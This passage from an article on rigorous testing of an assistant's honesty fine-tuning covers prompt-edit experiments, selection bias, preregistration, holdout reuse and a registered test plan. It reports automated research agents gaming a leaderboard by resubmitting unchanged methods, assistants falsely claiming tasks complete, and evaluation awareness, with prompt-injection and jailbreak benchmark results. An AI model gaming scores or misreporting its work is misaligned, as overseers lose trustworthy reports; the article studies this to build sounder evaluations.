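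CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and most of the prompts come from real conversations. An investigating model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. The question stays fixed so that the investigator can't redefine the behaviour to suit the results. The investigator makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, and CHIVE samples 30 new responses after each one. A separate model answers the fixed question for every response. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

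In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The misleading names had therefore caused most of the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as having none if the change is at most 15, leaving out cases in between. When they reimplemented the edits from a description in words, about 90 per cent of the results replicated. The baseline rate is probably a little too high because it comes from the same responses that led the investigator to flag the behaviour, but this bias is small compared with a change of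 50 points.

Such thresholds are more reliable with more responses. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, two sets of 30 responses will differ by 50 percentage points or more about once in 7,000 comparisons. With sets of 10, this happens about once in 25. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which reuses CHIVE to produce training data, samples only 10 responses per edit. That may be acceptable for training data, but a tester who tries many edits should retest the successful ones with more responses.

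The measured effects of edits are more reliable than the written explanations. Karvonen and colleagues think many of the explanations are partly wrong or leave out important details, so they don't treat them as ground truth. They also found that a model with tools for reading the investigated model's internal activations predicted the effects of edits no better than a model that had read only the conversation. Running an edit is therefore a better way to test a suspected cause than asking for an explanation, provided that testers can find an edit that changes only that cause.

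CHIVE's published experiments exclude behaviours that occur in fewer than 30 per cent of responses, so they don't cover rare failures. They also test how a prompt affects one model, so they don't measure the effect of training. To test the honesty fine-tuning, the company would have to make the same edits for the control and fine-tuned models. Suppose that silencing the test program's output raises the false-completion rate from 10 to 60 per cent in the control model, and from 5 to 55 per cent in the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuning has made the assistant slightly more honest in these jobs, but it hasn't made the assistant any better at handling a silent test program, because the edit adds 50 points in both models.

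## What should be fixed before the results are seen?

Once the company has tried several versions of its fine-tuning, run a series of held-out tests and done an adversarial search, it has many results to choose from. If it chooses which to announce after seeing them, its claim can appear confirmed by chance alone, even if every test was sound.

### How choosing the best result creates an improvement

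Suppose the company tries 20 variants of its honesty conversations, and none of them has any effect. Each measured improvement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the best variant will look about 3.7 points better than the control. A single variant would have only about a 3 per cent chance of showing an improvement that large. With 20 variants, there is also a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass the usual significance threshold in the right direction.

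Testing the winner on fresh prompts removes this error if it came from the choice of prompts and responses. But the variants may also differ in how well they suit the language model that generates the test prompts. If these differences also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will look about 5.3 points better on average. Fresh prompts from the same generator remove half of this. The other 2.6 points remain however many prompts the company collects, even if customers would notice no improvement.

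A model from a lucky training run will also do well on fresh prompts. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and the company trains each of 20 useless variants once, the best model really will be about 5.6 points better than the average one. New prompts will confirm this advantage, but it will disappear when the company repeats the training with new seeds, so the company has to retrain the chosen variant.

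Smaller decisions can have the same effect. Suppose the old and new assistants each make false claims on 140 of 1,000 prompts. The company reads the new assistant's failures, decides that 30 of those prompts were unfair and drops them. If the old assistant had failed on only 12 of the 30, the failure rate is now 13.2 per cent for the old assistant and 11.3 per cent for the new one. Dropping the prompts created this 1.9-point improvement, even though each of the 30 may have had a real flaw. The company should have looked for flawed prompts before seeing any responses, or checked both assistants' failures and successes by the same rules.

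### Preregistration

To preregister a study, researchers write down their hypothesis, data, exclusions and analysis, and deposit a dated copy before they see any results. Medical researchers do this in public trial registries, and Williams and colleagues did it with their forecasts for GPT-5.4. Readers can then tell which analyses the researchers chose in advance. Researchers may still depart from the plan, for example to correct an error, but they should say so and also report the result of the original analysis.

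A useful plan names one main outcome and one main comparison, and specifies which result would count against the claim. "We will test honesty on a range of tasks" is too vague, because it lets the company choose its tasks, grader and measure of success later.

Preregistration can't correct a bad design. If the company registers a plan to test mostly prompts that resemble its training data, it will still overestimate the average effect. Preregistration also doesn't prove that the company hadn't already run the test. Testing a language model may take a few hours, so a company could run ten tests privately and register the one it already knows will succeed. An outside auditor can prevent this by choosing the prompts after the company has handed over its models.

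### Exploring first and confirming later

Critics object that preregistration hinders exploration. Researchers often discover how a model behaves by reading its responses and following up on anything odd. For example, few people would have planned a test for jobs in which the test program prints nothing, and a company that looked only at its registered outcome might never notice the problem.

The usual reply is that researchers can explore freely on one set of data and then confirm what they find on another. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) is a clear example. A model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary", but early in training, Pythia language models tend to prefer "John", the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin investigated whether particular attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position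 in the text to another, caused this mistake.

They first replaced the output of every head, one at a time, on a set of selection prompts. In the official 160-million-parameter model, replacing the output made the right name more likely for 21 of the 144 heads. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts and froze the list. For the final test, they split the remaining names and sentence templates into two non-overlapping groups. They used one group to calculate a neutral replacement for each head's output, and the other to measure the effect of the replacements.

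The replacements shifted the preference towards the right name in all four models tested, and every 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero. On a stricter measure, which also compared the right name with an unrelated one, the interval excluded zero in only two of the four. The effect would probably have looked larger if Dahiya and Blondin had measured it on the selection prompts, because they kept only heads that helped on those prompts. The new names and templates are a good test of whether the finding depends on particular wording, but they belong to the same narrow task.

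They took similar care in identifying when the mistake was worst. A checkpoint can have the lowest accuracy partly through bad luck, so they chose it using one set of names and checked it with another. The second set gave the same checkpoint. Accuracy also fell below chance in all nine additional training runs they examined.

The honesty company could explore in the same way on a thousand old customer jobs, reading responses and changing its grader and training data as often as it likes. It would then write its plan and test the final version on new jobs. This answers most of the objection, but the second test costs money, and some discoveries come from a single pretraining run that nobody can afford to repeat. In that case, the company can still publish what it found if it labels the result as exploratory.

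### Sealed and reusable test sets

The simplest way to protect a confirmatory test is to have someone outside the development team hold the prompts, run the final models once and release the results. Once the results are released, the prompts are no longer fully held out. Writing a new set for every decision takes a lot of work, so teams tend to reuse the old one.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading this can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50 per cent accuracy. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero. About 500 variables pass this check by luck.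 A classifier that combined 500 of them was over 63 per cent accurate on the same holdout set.

Such weak correlations matter because the classifier combines many variables. The surviving variables have an average correlation of about 0.015 with the labels in the holdout set. Adding up 500 of them shifts the total towards the right answer by about 7.6, which is about a third of the total's standard deviation of 22.4. That shift makes the classifier right about 63 per cent of the time. The analyst built the classifier using thousands of checks of the holdout set, each of which revealed very little.

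Dwork and colleagues' solution, Thresholdout, limits what each check reveals. In the company's case, let d be the result of a test on an open set of development prompts, and h the result on the sealed set. A program that alone can read the sealed set reports

- d, if |h − d| is below a threshold T plus some random noise
- h plus random noise, if the difference is larger

Each answer of the second kind uses one unit of a fixed budget, and the program stops answering when the budget runs out. As long as the development results are roughly right, the company learns almost nothing about the sealed prompts and can keep asking. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

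The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of large discrepancies grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants in the theorem make the required set very large. If the company wants 100 answers, all correct to within 5 points with 95 per cent probability, and a budget of ten large discrepancies, it needs about 55 million sealed prompts. Smaller sets may work well, as they did in the experiments, which used less cautious settings than the proof requires, but they don't have the formal guarantee.

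*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes an algorithm that reveals even less. It is designed for competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A team sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old score. If the company's best false-completion rate so far were 12 per cent and the margin were 1 point, a variant with a rate of 11.6 would leave the displayed figure at 12, while one with a rate of 10.7 would change it to 11, after rounding. This would keep the company from building a method out of many tiny, lucky improvements.

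With k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's largest error is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). Under the usual method, used by the competition site Kaggle, the worst-case error grows far faster, with √k. In a real Kaggle competition where teams had overfitted little, the two leaderboards didn't differ significantly, so the protection had little downside there. But the Ladder estimates only the best result so far, so the company couldn't use it to compare all its variants. If one participant has several accounts, the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy also grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). Five teams at the company with separate access to the sealed set would create the same problem.

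*The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends that scientists form hypotheses on an exploration set, then confirm them on a holdout set before publication. Its method can handle a wider range of hypotheses than Thresholdout, but it returns only a yes or no for each one, so the company would not get an estimate of the effect.

All these guarantees apply only to the population the holdout came from. If the sealed prompts come from the company's generator, Thresholdout's estimates can be accurate for the generator's prompts and still mislead the company about its customers' jobs.

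Reuse has sometimes done less damage in practice than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that had been heavily used for about a decade. They followed the original procedures closely, yet accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Improvements on the old sets corresponded to even larger improvements on the new ones, whereas the newer models' advantage should have shrunk if they had mainly been fitted to the old test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because the old sets had been reused.

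Their result suggests that a heavily used test can still rank methods correctly. It also shows that even a careful copy of a test can be harder than the original, so the company should never compare the new assistant's rate on new prompts with the old assistant's rate on old ones. The evidence is about image classifiers, though, and reuse may be more harmful for language models because their developers can generate training data that resemble a known test.

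### When software searches for the training method

Selection becomes a larger problem when software can try hundreds of methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, used about 30 minutes of computing time on each, and saw the results on a shared leaderboard. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve all of them to score above zero.

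The team took several precautions against overfitting. The agents never saw the benchmarks' test examples, and a separate program returned only total scores. Before training, each agent had to write down its method and the reasons for it, and the system froze this description so that the agent couldn't invent a new explanation afterwards. The team also kept one more benchmark for each problem in an account the agents couldn't read, and never named it to them.

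On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method at the top of the leaderboard did better than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues chose methods for further tests by taking the leading ones and picking whichever scored highest on the hidden benchmark. They acknowledge that this made the hidden benchmark a validation set for that choice. Their final test was Petri, in which another model holds conversations designed to provoke the misbehaviour. They hadn't used Petri to select anything in this experiment, and the chosen methods almost always did better on it than the untrained models.

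The best method for deception on the leaderboard closed 82 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, but Chen and colleagues note that taking the best of roughly 150 noisy results biases such figures upwards. They also ran Petri tests on four methods from different parts of the deception ranking. On a scale where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The winner therefore showed no visible improvement over the middle method on an independent test. On prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in its data, the winner did slightly better than the middle method, scoring 2.1 against 2.5. With only four methods tested per problem, this is weak evidence that progress levels off. The method near the bottom of the deception ranking scored worse than the untrained model,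 which suggests that extra training alone doesn't explain the winners' success.

One of their experiments shows why a single held-out test is not enough. The team had agents optimise one prompt injection benchmark and tested the winning method on three others:

| Benchmark | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (optimised) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
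| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark for this problem, differs considerably from the others because its models use tools. If it had been the only check, the method would have seemed to generalise almost perfectly. A similar experiment on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) also found that optimising for one benchmark brought almost no average improvement on the rest.

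A rule set in advance can also be too lenient. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, but their samples were so small that a score could fall by about 11 points without failing the check. On a test of following instructions, the reported method scored lower than the untrained model for all ten problems. Each drop was within the permitted margin, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance.

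The agents sometimes exploited chance deliberately. The team confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of these an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported method. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns more generally that optimisation concentrates automated researchers' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Hidden benchmarks reduce this risk only where they measure what the reviewers overlook. A company that uses such agents should record every method they try and reserve at least one final test that is not used to search for methods or choose the winner.

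### Choosing test tasks at random

Even if the test questions are hidden, a developer can concentrate on the kinds of task it expects in the test. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants good performance on all tasks that matter to society, but knows only some of them. If it publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no incentive to improve on any others.

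Suppose instead that the evaluator draws one task at random from a private set after the developer has finished the model. The developer does best to improve on every task that it thinks might come up, including some that the evaluator may not have. Let μ be the importance of each task and π̃ the probability that the developer gives it. The loss compared with the best possible model is then

loss ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π̃)

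Here B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task, and TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the two sets of weights differ. If the developer's expectations match what matters, the loss is zero. But a developer that expects only coding tasks will still train only for coding.

A score from one task is very noisy. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, drawing ten tasks instead of one reduces the standard error from 15 points to about 4.7. But the developer can learn from each published draw what kinds of task the evaluator has. After t rounds of k tasks each, Truong and colleagues bound the loss by 4B · kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of possible tasks and B is the largest possible loss. With 200 possible tasks and ten per round, this bound exceeds B after seven rounds and so guarantees nothing. Truong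 and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep adding tasks to cover the gaps they discover, because new questions from the same distribution don't solve the problem.

Thresholdout and the Ladder address a different danger, which is overfitting to a fixed set of questions. A random draw gives the developer a reason to improve on more kinds of task. The honesty company can get both benefits if an auditor draws the final jobs at random from all its customers' work and keeps them private.

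### A test plan for the honesty claim

After exploring on old jobs, the company could register a plan like this one:

| Decision | What the company fixes in advance |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fine-tuning on the honesty conversations lowers the false-completion rate by more than the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. A reduction of 4 points or more would matter to customers. |
| Target population | All jobs that customers give the current assistant in the month after the company hands over its models, with each job counting equally |
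| Arms | Control, placebo and honesty conversations, with the same base model, later training and tools |
| Training runs | 16 per arm, with new seeds and a final recipe |
| Prompt sample | 2,000 jobs that an outside auditor draws at random from that month |
| Distant tests | 300 jobs each from a new author, in a new format and of a new kind, with separate results |
| Grader checks | Human labels for 2,000 random responses per arm, from people who don't know the arm, and a separate correction for each arm |
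| Evaluation awareness | 200 jobs in two versions, one that looks like real work and one that looks like a test, for every arm |
| Adversarial search | 1,000 attempts on each of three randomly chosen models from the placebo and honesty arms, with a method developed on another assistant |
| Result against the claim | The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction lies entirely below 4 points |

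The main comparison is between the placebo and honesty arms. The company should report the distant tests and the adversarial search separately and not average them into the main result.

The number of runs comes from a calculation that assumes a standard deviation of 3 points between runs and of 20 points in the effect between jobs, a false-completion rate of about 10 per cent, and a grader that disagrees with people on 5 per cent of responses. Under these assumptions, the runs contribute about 1.1 to the variance of the estimated reduction, the grader correction about 0.5, and the choice of jobs and responses about 0.3. Together these give a standard error of about 1.4 points and a confidence interval of about ±2.8 points. If the true reduction is 4 points, the interval has roughly an 80 per cent chance of being entirely above zero.

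If the fine-tuning does nothing, there is also roughly an 80 per cent chance that the interval will lie entirely below 4 points and so count against the claim. For example, an estimated reduction of 1 point would give an interval from −1.8 to 3.8. An estimate of 2 points would give an interval from −0.8 to 4.8. Because that includes both zero and 4, the company should report that the test was inconclusive. It shouldn't add more runs until the result becomes significant, unless the plan included a rule for doing so.

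The rate could fall on average but rise in some kinds of work. The company should therefore specify, before seeing the results, separate comparisons for near-training chat, other chat and agentic tasks, with 98.3 per cent intervals to allow for making three comparisons. If the rate rises in any of the three and the interval excludes zero, the company can't claim that the fine-tuning helps with all the assistant's work, even if the average has fallen.

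The plan also has to say how to handle jobs that nobody can test, for example because a website has changed or a customer refuses permission. Someone who hasn't seen any responses should decide which jobs to drop, and the company should publish how many were dropped and why. If 40 of the 2,000 jobs are missing, they could change the average effect by about 2 points in either direction, so the company should give the result under both extremes. If a job crashes, the company should keep it in the comparison, because the fine-tuning may have caused the crash, and report the crashes in each arm.

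The final report should include the registered plan and every departure from it, the result for each training run, the rates before and after the grader correction, and every confirmed failure from the adversarial search. It should also state how many variants the company tried before choosing this one.
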